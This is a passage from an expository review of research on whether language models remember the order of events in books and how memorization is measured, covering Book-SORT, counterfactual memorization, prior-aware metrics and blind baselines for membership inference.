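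These figures are approximate because the no-text scores are not broken down by length of excerpt. Short excerpts contain only fairly close pairs, and a baseline for those pairs alone might be higher. A baseline of 0.60 would lower the estimate from 0.89 to about 0.88 for short excerpts and from 0.55 to about 0.48 for long ones. The change is smaller for short excerpts because their with-text score is high, while the score for long excerpts is middling.

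With the text in the prompt, accuracy was higher when the passages were farther apart and lower when the excerpt was longer. The drop from 95% to 79% on longer excerpts probably understates the effect of length, because long excerpts also contain the most distant pairs, which are easier to order. Models did about as well on Eddington's physics as on the detective stories, with no significant difference, as would be expected if they were finding each passage in the excerpt and comparing positions. If they had depended on plot, they would have had trouble with the physics book, which has no plot.

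Search was a poor substitute for the continuous text, with scores of only 55% to 67%, probably in part because needed passages were missing. Pink and colleagues divided the books into chunks averaging about 183 words and converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A search program then found the chunks whose numbers were closest to those of the question. In a trial, the ten best matches included the needed chunks 91% of the time when the query contained only the passages, but 73% of the time when it also asked for their order. The prompt had room for only the two best matches, so the needed text must have been missing at least as often as these figures imply. Pink and colleagues also trained two models further on the books, but this did not measurably improve the models' accuracy.

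### Readers of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*

To find out whether people can do the task from memory, Pink and colleagues invited members of the book website Goodreads who had finished Christie's novel within the previous 30 days. They used the answers of 155 people who correctly answered at least three of four questions about the plot. These readers had finished the book an average of 7.5 days earlier. Each judged about ten pairs, chosen at random from 540, for a total of 1,570 judgments.

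They were right 64% of the time for 50-word passages and 56% for 20-word passages. Like the models, they did better when the passages were farther apart. They reliably beat chance only at distances of more than 4,000 words. Their best result was 76%, on 50-word passages more than 25,000 words apart.

Pink and colleagues compared these scores with chance and do not report testing people who had not read the novel. The scores therefore do not show how much of the readers' accuracy came from memory and how much from guesses that any experienced reader of detective stories could make. The 76% score for widely separated passages is the hardest to interpret, because those passages are also among the easiest to order without having read the book. If people who had never read it scored 60% on those pairs, the correction formula would put the remembered share at 0.40. If they scored 70%, it would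 be 0.20. Using chance as the baseline gives 0.52.

GPT-4's scores without the text show roughly how large the error could be. If non-readers did exactly as well as GPT-4, the estimated share of 50-word pairs whose order readers remembered would be about 16%, rather than the 28% estimated by comparison with chance. For 20-word pairs, the estimate would fall from 12% to 6%. But GPT-4's scores cover all nine books and only pairs at most 16,000 words apart, and people may use the clues better or worse than GPT-4 did. Testing non-readers would be easy, since they would not have to read a novel first. Testing a second group that had read only a plot summary would show how much of the readers' success came from knowing the outline of the story.

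The human scores also can't serve as a benchmark for the models' scores of 77% to 95%, because the models answered with a short excerpt in the prompt, while the readers answered days after finishing an entire novel.

### The whole novel in the prompt

Two later studies made the comparison fairer by giving models the full text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (about 94,000 tokens). Both used 990 of the human judgments, which came from 97 readers and covered 296 pairs of 50-word passages.

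Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025), in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*, tested Llama 3.1 8B in two forms. The ordinary form uses full attention, so the model can draw on every earlier token of the prompt as it processes a new one. Its accuracy was close to that of the human readers across the range of distances. The other form replaces full attention with EM-LLM, a method closer to human recall. EM-LLM divides the text into episodes, starting a new one wherever the model gave the next token a low probability. The model works with a window of 4,096 tokens and can retrieve up to 4,096 more from earlier episodes that resemble the text it is processing.

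With EM-LLM, the model's accuracy at ordering passages from across the whole book fell to chance, even when it had retrieved the right episodes. It could still order passages from shorter excerpts if enough of the excerpt fitted into its context window. Pink, Saxena and Toneva think the retrieved episodes probably carry no information about when they occurred.

The EM-LLM result also suggests that general knowledge contributed little to the ordinary form's success. Both forms have the same weights, and so the same general knowledge, and both received the same questions. If the order of many pairs had been easy to guess, the EM-LLM form should have beaten chance even without information about position, but it didn't. A no-text run on the 296 pairs would be better evidence, because fetched episodes in the wrong order could have misled the model and hidden some of what it could guess. Pink,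 Saxena and Toneva include a no-text baseline for the shorter excerpts, but they compare the whole-book scores only with chance and human performance.

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models to see how they produce the answer. They gave the whole novel to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Both models were near chance on pairs of passages that were close together and reached at least 70% accuracy on distant pairs. The 70B model beat the human readers on pairs 16,000 to 24,000 words apart, and the 8B model did not differ significantly from them at any distance.

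The model contains many attention heads, small units that each carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In both sizes of Llama, as the model read a passage in the question, one head carried forward a signal from the place where the passage had occurred in the novel. The signal varied with that position. The researchers had found it by running the models on 60,000 random nouns, so it could not depend on anything about stories. When they removed the signal while the model read the two passages, accuracy fell by 10% to 15%, to near chance. In the 8B model, making the signal 1.75 times as strong raised accuracy by up to 9%.

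This evidence differs in kind from a no-text baseline. A model that worked out the order from plot events, such as marriages and murders, would not need a position signal, so removing the signal should have left much of its accuracy intact. The same study found that shuffling the novel made no significant difference to accuracy, which also suggests that the model did not rely on the plot.

The signal seems to matter less over short stretches. In a small experiment, the 8B model had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. With a 500-word excerpt, the rank correlation between its answers and the true order was 0.63, and removing the head lowered it only to 0.54. With 25,000 words, it fell from 0.31 to 0.11. Over 500 words, the model must have had other ways to find the order. It may have used general knowledge to judge which passages followed on from each other, but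 the experiment had no condition without the text that could confirm this.

### Newer models

The follow-up studies do not test the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on Book-SORT. Besides Llama 3.1, the 2026 study includes small tests of Mistral 7B v0.2 and Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 60% and 65% with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, as do those tested in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet and colleagues, 2025), which presents a related benchmark. On that benchmark, GPT-4, several Claude models, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini had trouble keeping track of related events in texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

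The closest test of a 2026 model is much harder than putting two passages in order. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) shuffled the sentences of passages from Project Gutenberg books and asked Qwen3.5-4B to restore the complete order. The model had only the content of the sentences to work from, as in a no-text condition. Although it had trained on this task in a run of 20,000 examples, its score approached zero as the passages grew towards 32,000 tokens.

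The number of comparisons helps explain the failure. A solver may have to compare every sentence with every other to find which are neighbours, and 100 sentences make 4,950 pairs. A model could be right about most pairs and still fail to restore the whole sequence. Qwen3.5-4B is also a small model, so its failure is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do on a single pair.

Two changes since 2024 could raise the no-text score if someone ran Book-SORT on today's models. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and may make better use of the clues in two passages than a model that had to answer immediately with a letter. The books have also been freely available for longer, Christie's since October 2022 and the other eight since early 2024, so newer models are more likely to have trained on them. A score of 65% without the text could come from better guessing,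 memory of the books, or both.

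## What does it mean if training on a book makes no difference?

The model may have stored nothing about the order of the book's passages, or it may have stored the order in a form it couldn't use to answer the question. The test may also have been too weak to show an effect. Pink and colleagues faced this problem when they trained two models on the Book-SORT books. The models got better at predicting the books' wording, but no better at identifying which of two passages came first.

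### What each comparison removes

Pink and colleagues used the instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.2. They cut the books into chunks of 5,000 words and gave each chunk its book's title, which made 116 training samples. They mixed these with 3,500 unrelated instructions and answers, because a model trained only on novels may lose its ability to follow instructions. Training lasted up to five epochs, or passes through the mixture, with 19 weight updates in each. They then ran the test with no excerpt in the prompt.

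The researchers compared these book-trained models with three other versions.

| Comparison version | What a gain over it rules out as the sole cause | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | Knowledge the model already had | Any effect of further training |
| Instructions only | Practice with the instructions | The plot in outline, the author's style, longer training samples |
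| Instructions and book summaries | The plot, as far as the summaries give it | Details, exact wording, the order of passages, longer training samples |

The instruction-only version is a better baseline than the original model because further training can change a model's answers whatever the training text contains. The amount of training was closely matched, since 3,500 samples in batches of 192 also take 19 steps.

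The summaries control for secondhand knowledge. A model that knows from a summary that a character marries midway through a novel and dies at the end can put many passages about her in order.

### Better predictions but the same answers

To check that the models had learned something from the books, Pink and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, then

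perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

The book-trained models had substantially lower perplexity on the test passages than the instruction-only models, so they had learned something from the books, but perhaps not the passages themselves. A model that has picked up Christie's style and the name Poirot will predict any page of the novel better, including pages it has never seen.

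A stricter check would compare two versions of a passage that differ only in wording. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, describes such a test. The researchers put one of two paraphrases into a model's training data, then checked which one the model gave a higher probability. Models began to give the paraphrase they were trained on a higher probability after as few as four copies. The book-trained models were trained on each chunk up to five times, so they may have remembered some exact wording, although the two training set-ups differ.

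Despite this learning, Pink and colleagues found no significant difference in passage-ordering accuracy between the book-trained and instruction-only versions of either model at any epoch, using McNemar's test.

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips from wrong to right or back, so the researchers also used a finer measure:

log [p(correct letter) / (p(A) + p(B))].

If training raises the correct letter's share of the probability from 40% to 45%, this measure goes up even though the model still answers wrongly. After one epoch, training on the books gave a very slightly better result than the other conditions (p < 0.01). Pink and colleagues say the difference could have come from the length of the book chunks, since the instruction samples were much shorter. They could have tested this by training another version on 5,000-word chunks of unrelated books.

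Training also made Llama 3 8B slightly worse at ordering passages when the prompt included an excerpt. Its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.90 after one epoch on the books and to 0.88 after three. One epoch on instructions alone lowered it to 0.91, so most of the early loss did not come from the books. If the researchers had compared the book-trained model only with the original, this kind of loss could have hidden a small gain from memory. The model still scored 0.88 with the text, so its failure without the text was not because it misunderstood the task.

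### Did the training show the models the order?

The models may have failed to store the order of scenes because the training did little to teach it. Learning to predict the next word could teach a model which scene follows which within a chunk. But each chunk was a separate sample, so the model could learn to predict chunk 9 without learning that chunk 8 came before it. Passages more than 5,000 words apart were always in different chunks. The plot and the chapter headings, which were kept in the chunks, gave some indirect clues to the order of the chunks.

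When a text is in the prompt, the model keeps a record of each token while it works on the question. The position signal that Pink and colleagues found in their 2026 study is part of that record. In training, the record disappears after each step, and only the change in the weights remains. So a model that answers questions about order by looking up positions in the prompt has no positions to look up when the book was only in its training data.

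### Knowledge that a question cannot reach

A model can memorise a text word for word and still be unable to answer simple questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models*, using six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on the biographies, in one case with 540 passes through the data, until it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

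A model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one version of each biography got 9.7% of the answers right. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name, and it got 33% of those right. When they instead trained a model on five versions of each biography, with different wording and the sentences in different orders, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. With one version of each person's biography, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name, when its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. With five shuffled versions, a probe could identify nearly every fact as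 soon as the model had read the person's name.

The Book-SORT models were trained on only one version of each book, with the sentences in the same order. Even if they had memorised a passage, they might be able to recall it only when given the sentences before it, and the question does not include those sentences.

A model whose answers don't improve after training on a book may still be able to retrieve information from it by reciting the text first. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, to memorise numbered Wikipedia passages. When they asked for a particular sentence, the model reproduced it exactly 34.5% of the time, and most of its successes were first sentences. When it recited the whole passage before answering, it succeeded 98.5% of the time.

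They also asked factual questions about memorised passages and included a baseline model that had not memorised them:

| Condition | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Passages not memorised | 9.0% |
| Passage memorised, immediate answer | 24.3% |
| Passage memorised, recited before the answer | 57.7% |
| Passage in the prompt | 73.7% |

The correction formula, with a baseline of 9.0%, gives a remembered share of 17% for immediate answers and 54% after recitation. The training was the same in both cases, so the formula estimates how much a model can use in a given test, not how much it has stored. Recitation helped only when the model recited the right passage. The model scored 18.7% when the question included the number of a random passage.

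Much stronger models also fail to recall some of what they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when shown the original text that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could usually answer each of four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall without it.

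The models in the Book-SORT experiment had to answer with a letter straight away, so they could not recite or reason first. If researchers allowed this, they would have to let the instruction-only versions do the same, because reasoning also helps a model use clues in the passages.

Book-SORT makes recall easier in one way, because the question quotes both passages exactly. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise a correct answer among several options when they could not produce it themselves. Anyone who thinks the book-trained models had stored the order of the passages would have to explain why such strong cues did not help them recall it.

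Probes could help show whether the model learned something from the book that its answers don't reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested three models and found, on average, 40% more factual knowledge in their internal states than in their answers. Researchers could train a probe to predict a passage's position in the book from the model's internal state. They would also need to train a probe on the instruction-only version, because style and plot give clues to position too.

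### What the test could have missed

If the researchers used a large part of Book-SORT's 34,400 pairs, the number of questions was probably not the main weakness. Suppose they used 10,000 pairs, and the two versions of a model differed in correctness on 2,000 of them. McNemar's test would find a significant difference if one version answered 1,044 of those 2,000 correctly and the other answered 956, a gap of 0.88 percentage points in overall accuracy. A true gain of about 1.25 points would reach significance four times out of five. With a baseline accuracy of 0.52, a model would gain that much by remembering the order of 2.6% of the pairs. The real test would be somewhat less sensitive because several pairs come from each excerpt, but it should not have missed a large effect.

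A bigger problem is that only about one Book-SORT pair in six has passages more than 4,000 words apart, the distance beyond which human readers reliably beat chance. No pair from the short excerpts has passages that far apart. A model that remembered the book as well as a human reader might therefore also have scored close to chance on most of the test.

The training also didn't match the test well. Nearby passages were usually in the same chunk, so the models saw their order during training, but the distant pairs, which human readers find easiest, were in separate chunks.

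The training may also have been too light. It used five exposures, compared with hundreds for Allen-Zhu and Li and 100 epochs for Zhu and colleagues. Some of the test passages may not have been in the training data at all, because 116 chunks of 5,000 words contain at most 580,000 words, while the nine books have about 654,000.

A positive control would show whether the test can detect memory in the weights. Researchers could train a model on one book until it can recite long stretches, then ask it to order passages from that book. If it still scored near chance, too little training could not explain the result. Researchers could also give the model practice in using whatever it has stored by training it to answer order questions about some books and testing it on others. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about people.

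### Can a model tell when it learned something?

Studies from 2025 show that a model's weights can hold some information about the order of its training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts about famous people in sequence. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model could not use knowledge from earlier training. Afterwards, a probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy. In a version with two sets, the researchers trained the model to report which set a person came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time for people left out of the training for that task.

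Their controls work like a no-text baseline. Probes scored 50% both on a model that had not trained on the sets and on one that had trained on all of them mixed together from the start. The signal therefore came from the order of training, not from the people or their descriptions.

Probing for training order would probably be less useful for a novel. In the original experiment, each training set had its own people, but Poirot appears throughout *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, so a probe would have to detect when the model was trained on a particular passage. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the same people in both of two sets and varied only the questions, probes could tell which set a question came from only about 60% of the time. After further training on mixed data, they could no longer do even that. Training would also have to follow the order of the book, but developers usually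 shuffle training samples, and over five epochs the model is trained on the first chapter again after the last.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a related effect to trace where a text came from. A model is more likely to repeat text that it saw late in training, so the probabilities it gives to texts can carry information about the order in which it saw them. For a novel, researchers could test this by training one copy of a model once through the book from beginning to end, and another on the same chunks in reverse order. If the training order left a usable trace, the two copies should tend to disagree about which passages came first.

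What a model has learned about the current year is general knowledge, not memory of a particular text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates what year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, the estimate was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. A model can learn this from the dates and tenses in its training texts without any record of when it was trained on them.

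### Would the models have remembered facts any better?

Pink and colleagues conclude that memory in the weights of current models "supports semantic but not episodic long-term memory". They base the semantic part on models' good results in general knowledge exams. But models learn the facts in those exams from large training data that may state each fact many times in different words, whereas the two models trained on the books saw each chunk no more than five times, always in the same words. The comparison therefore changes the training as well as the kind of memory. A fairer comparison would test the book-trained models on facts from the same books.

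A model might fail questions about a book even after training on it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, then asked it four-option questions about them without showing it the texts. The original model got 39.49% right, and the trained model scored lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of text harmed the model's general abilities and that each fact appeared in too few forms.

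They then had GPT-4 Turbo pick out the people, places and ideas in each text and write many new passages about how they were related. Training on these passages, which came to 455 million tokens, raised the score to 56.22%. With the original model as the baseline, the correction formula gives a remembered share of 28%. The new passages drew on the same 265 texts, so the earlier failure did not show the weights were unable to hold the facts. Similar training might also help with the order of events, for example if the new passages described how each scene led to later ones.

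There is some evidence that the order of events is harder for a model to learn than facts. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on *Hamlet* with the characters' names changed. They either put the earlier scenes in the prompt or trained the model on them. On questions about facts, the model scored 58.8 out of 100 with the scenes in the prompt and 53.6 after training. On questions about how relationships had changed, which require keeping track of the story over time, it scored 43.7 and 22.7. But the paper reports no score for a model without the scenes. *Hamlet* was very probably in Llama's original training data, so the new training may have contributed little to the 53.6.

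Pink and colleagues also give a more cautious conclusion, that the result suggests current forms of memory in the weights do not support functions like those of episodic memory. This is easier to defend, because information that a model can't use does not function as memory, even if a probe can find it. But it still goes beyond what they tested. They used two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, trained them lightly on a single version of each book, and tested only immediate answers. If the book-trained models could answer factual questions about the books better than the instruction-only versions, the case for a special weakness with order would be much stronger. If not, the more likely explanation is that the training left them with little usable knowledge of the books.

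## What can be compared when the text was already in the training data?

Pink and colleagues could compare book-trained models with others because they did the extra training themselves. Nobody outside the developer can make that comparison for a novel in a commercial model's original training data. There is no version of the model that had the same training without the novel, and making one would cost about as much as making the original.

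Researchers can make three other comparisons. They can train smaller models, some with the text and some without it. They can vary the finished model's prompt to see whether a continuation is likely only after the words that precede it in the text. Or they can compare the model's results on the text with its results on texts it can't have seen, such as novels published after its training ended. Most of this research measures whether models predict or reproduce a text's wording, but the same comparisons would work with questions about order.

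### Training some models with the text and some without

Counterfactual memorization is the difference that a document's presence in the training data makes to a model's performance on that document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, estimated it by training many models on random subsets of one collection. For a document x,

mem(x) = (mean performance on x of models trained with x) − (mean performance on x of models trained without x).

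Performance here means the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly given all the earlier tokens.

Suppose models trained with a document predict its tokens with an accuracy of 0.90. If models trained without it reach 0.85, the document's score is the difference, 0.05, and the models could have learned almost everything they needed from other documents. If models trained without it reach 0.10, the score is 0.80, and nearly all of the accuracy depends on training on the document. A researcher who tested only the models trained with the document would see 0.90 in both cases.

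The measure is a plain subtraction, so it ignores how much room there was for improvement. The correction formula would give 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 in the first case and 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 in the second.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues took the idea from the distinction between episodic and semantic memory. They wanted a measure that would pick out details of particular events and exclude common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is a city in France. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. Using the same 400 models for every document in a collection takes far less computation than training a new pair of models for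 each document. The models were small, with 112 million weights, and went through their training data 60 times.

The models trained on news predicted 47.6% of the tokens in their own training articles and 31.1% in articles set aside for testing, which suggests an average score of roughly 0.165. Individual articles varied widely:

| News text | Score |
|---|---|
| A 1937 item printed entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
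| A recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| A report on a school that withdrew a student's suspension | 0.28 |
| A stock-options notice, one of many written to the same template | 0.04 |

The highest-scoring texts were mostly unusual ones, such as tables, text in all capitals and passages in several languages. Reports of specific events came next, and template texts scored lowest. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them. Researchers should therefore report both averages as well as the difference, since a score of 0.02 could come from averages of 0.90 and 0.88 or of 0.12 and 0.10.

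Near-duplicates also lower a document's score, because they usually stay in the training data when researchers leave that document out. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. A training collection could contain dozens of copies of a famous novel. A model might know the novel almost by heart, but the novel would score near zero because leaving out one copy would change very little. To measure memory of the novel, researchers would have to leave out every copy together.

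The same models can show how one document affects predictions about another. In one case, a newspaper's report of an ice hockey match raised accuracy on a different website's report of the same match by 0.067. Researchers could measure secondhand knowledge of a novel the same way, by training models with and without its reviews and summaries and testing them on the novel itself.

### How many training runs are enough?

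Two training runs on the same data give somewhat different models, so a single pair of models can't reliably show the effect of one document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues divided their 400 models into separate sets and checked whether the sets produced the same ranking of documents. The rankings were unstable with six models per set but matched closely with 96. The ranking from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400.

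A design that takes less compute uses only two models, each trained on a random half of the texts. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private information in language models, shows that the difference between two such models is correct on average but noisy for any single text. That may be acceptable to someone who only needs an average over thousands of passages.

*Hubble*, the memorisation study that also tested paraphrases, applies this approach to larger models. Its main set has eight models, with 1 or 8 billion weights and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training data. Each "standard" model has a "perturbed" partner trained in nearly the same way, except that the researchers inserted extra texts, including passages from Project Gutenberg books. They randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the choice was random, passages with no copies are a fair baseline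 for passages with 16 copies. The insertions made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token training set, so they hardly changed the rest of the training. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts.

The *Hubble* models remembered a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, and could forget a text that appeared only early in training. So two models trained on a novel the same number of times can still differ in how much of it they remember. The inserted book passages are short, so the models are better suited to tests of wording than to tests of order across a whole novel.

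All these experiments measure memory in models that researchers trained for the purpose. They can show which kinds of text a model can predict without having seen them, but they don't provide a baseline for a particular commercial model. A larger model may both remember more of a novel and correctly guess more of it, so researchers can't assume that either average from these experiments applies to that model.

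### Can a model recite a passage that was removed from its training data?

Models can often complete a passage that was removed from their training data, mainly because removing a passage seldom removes everything that resembles it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers deleted all exact copies of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

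Liu and colleagues next deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The share of sequences that a retrained model could complete fell to about 1%, and these were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They then searched the original training data for a random selection of the sequences that survived deletion and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no case in which a model had produced distinctive prose without a similar text to learn it from.

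The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence that a model could guess a page of a novel, and better evidence that a search for exact copies misses a lot. For example, the British and American editions of a novel may differ in spelling and punctuation, so deleting one would leave the other in the training data. The sequences in such experiments also include a lot of text that isn't literature. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-copy test on a model with about 1 billion weights and 1,000 memorised sequences. Many of the sequences found were software licences and other standard wording.

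In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues taught models texts that the training data didn't contain. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions, random tokens replaced about half of the original ones. After fine-tuning on these, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could recite the original. The damaged versions carried information about the text, although a search for long matching sequences would not have found them. So a baseline model "trained without the text" may still have learned it from versions that the search missed.

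### Comparing the true opening with unrelated ones

Another approach needs only the finished model and its probabilities. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training text into an opening p and a continuation s. They compare the probability of the continuation after its true opening with its average probability after c other openings, q₁ to q_c, drawn at random from the training data:

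ratio = P(s | p) / [(1/c) × Σ P(s | qᵢ)].

A continuation that is common everywhere gets a low ratio. For example, "John Doe" is a stock name for an unknown man. If its probability is 0.30 after the opening "The murder was committed by" and averages 0.10 after unrelated openings, its ratio is 3. A rare name that also has a probability of 0.30 after its true opening but averages 0.0001 elsewhere has a ratio of 3,000. These probabilities are invented, but the published ratios cover a similar range. The line "and is a tributary to Saginaw Bay" scored 2.9, and "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" scored 3,358.

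A sequence counts as memorised only if the continuation is reasonably likely after its true opening and the ratio exceeds a threshold. Tiwari and colleagues set the threshold for each model at the average ratio for stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". This threshold is workable but does not control the rate of false positives.

To test whether the ratio tracks counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 sequences from Wikipedia articles, each ending in a name. Some names were common, such as "United States of America", which appears about 500 times in the collection, and others appeared only once. They trained a small model on the full collection and then 50 more, each without one of the sequences, and repeated this with different random starting points. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, so a straight-line relationship with one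 measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The researchers recommend the ratio for ranking sequences, not as a replacement for the counterfactual score.

They then applied it to two families of models with up to 13 billion weights, using 5,000 random openings for each average. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised were statistically common. The share was highest when the continuation was a four-token name. It was still about 40% in a set of 1,000 sequences that each appeared only once in the training data, since a unique sequence can still end in words that the model would often produce anyway.

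An average over 5,000 openings can be unreliable for rare continuations. If a continuation has a probability of 0.5 after one opening that happens to suit it, and almost zero after the others, the average is about 0.0001. Without that opening, the average might have been a hundred times lower and the ratio a hundred times higher.

A more serious problem for studying the order of events is that the ratio is also high when the continuation follows logically from the opening. The metric controls for how common a continuation is in general, but not for how easy it is to guess from what came before. A model that can count will give "5, 6, 7, 8" a high probability after "1, 2, 3, 4" and a low one after a random web page. Similarly, suppose "the bill" has a probability of 0.60 after "He finished his lasagna and asked for" and averages 0.0002 after unrelated openings. The ratio is 3,000, the same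 as for the rare name, although knowing the usual order of events in a restaurant is enough to explain it.

Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing related openings. If "the bill" had an average probability of 0.55 at the same point in other restaurant scenes, the ratio would be 0.60 / 0.55, or about 1.1. For a novel, they could use openings from similar scenes in other books. It is difficult to find scenes that give the same clues but come from texts that do not copy or retell the novel.

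The ratio can also fail to detect a text the model remembers. Training on a text may make its wording more likely after any opening, which raises the average probability along with the probability after the true opening. A widely quoted line could get a low ratio for this reason. Tiwari and colleagues limit their large tests to models without the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, because the random openings have to resemble the model's training data.

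### Comparing older books with newer ones

A third approach keeps the same model and compares the text with a different one. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shortcut of this kind for measuring counterfactual memorization, which replaces the error of a retrained model with the original model's error on unseen strings that are about as frequent as the string being tested. For a novel, the obvious comparison is another novel published after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

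Suppose a model puts 80% of passage pairs in the correct order for novels published before the training cutoff and 55% for novels published after it. With 0.55 as the baseline, the correction formula gives a remembered share of 0.25 / 0.45, or 56%. But if the older novels are easier to order, and a model that had never seen them would have scored 70%, the true share is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

The two groups can easily differ in this way. Older novels may introduce characters more formally or jump between timelines less often, which would make their passages easier to order. Newer ones mention recent events and technology. The older books that researchers know to be in the training data also tend to be well known, so a model may have learned their plots from reviews, study guides and encyclopedia articles.

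Comparing famous books with obscure ones of the same age would remove the difference in date but not in fame. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses a comparison like this to estimate how many weights a model has. A model's "lifted accuracy" is its accuracy at predicting the next token in a famous text, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, minus its average accuracy on obscure ones. If it gets 0.70 on *Alice* and 0.40 on the obscure texts, the lifted accuracy is 0.30. Some of that difference could arise because *Alice* has simpler prose or is quoted elsewhere. Nikolić also warns that a baseline from only a few texts may add more noise than it removes, and uses the uncorrected accuracy as well.

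### Classifiers that never consult the model

Differences between older and newer texts have undermined much of the research on membership inference, the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Researchers test membership inference methods on a mixture of texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight of these mixtures. For each one, they built a simple classifier that used only the texts, not the model. All eight classifiers separated the two groups better than the best published membership inference method.

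| Test collection | Measure | Best method using the model | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books from before and after the cutoff | Correct ranking of a random pair | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and from 2023 on | Training texts found, at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Training texts found, at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

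In the first row, the score is the chance of ranking a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it, so guessing gives 50%. The older passages came from books that GPT-3 was known to have memorised, and the newer ones from books first published in or after 2023. The classifier used only the words in each passage, not their order, and succeeded partly by learning characters' names. When Das and colleagues tested it only on authors whose work it had not trained on, its score fell to 80.3%, still far above chance. For Wikipedia, checking the latest date mentioned in each article identified 52.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the other texts.

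The Gutenberg result shows how hard it is to match two groups of books. Both groups contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910, and they were split by whether the books joined the website before or after February 2019. But the website had changed the format of the notice at the front of its books, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with links ending in ".html". When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting and used only the text of the books, their classifier still found 16.6% of the training texts at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 1% for guessing.

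Narrowing the gap in dates helps by removing most of the difference between the two groups of texts, but detection methods then find few of the training texts. One collection compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best method that used the model found 2.5% of the training texts, and the classifier that didn't use the model found 2.7%.

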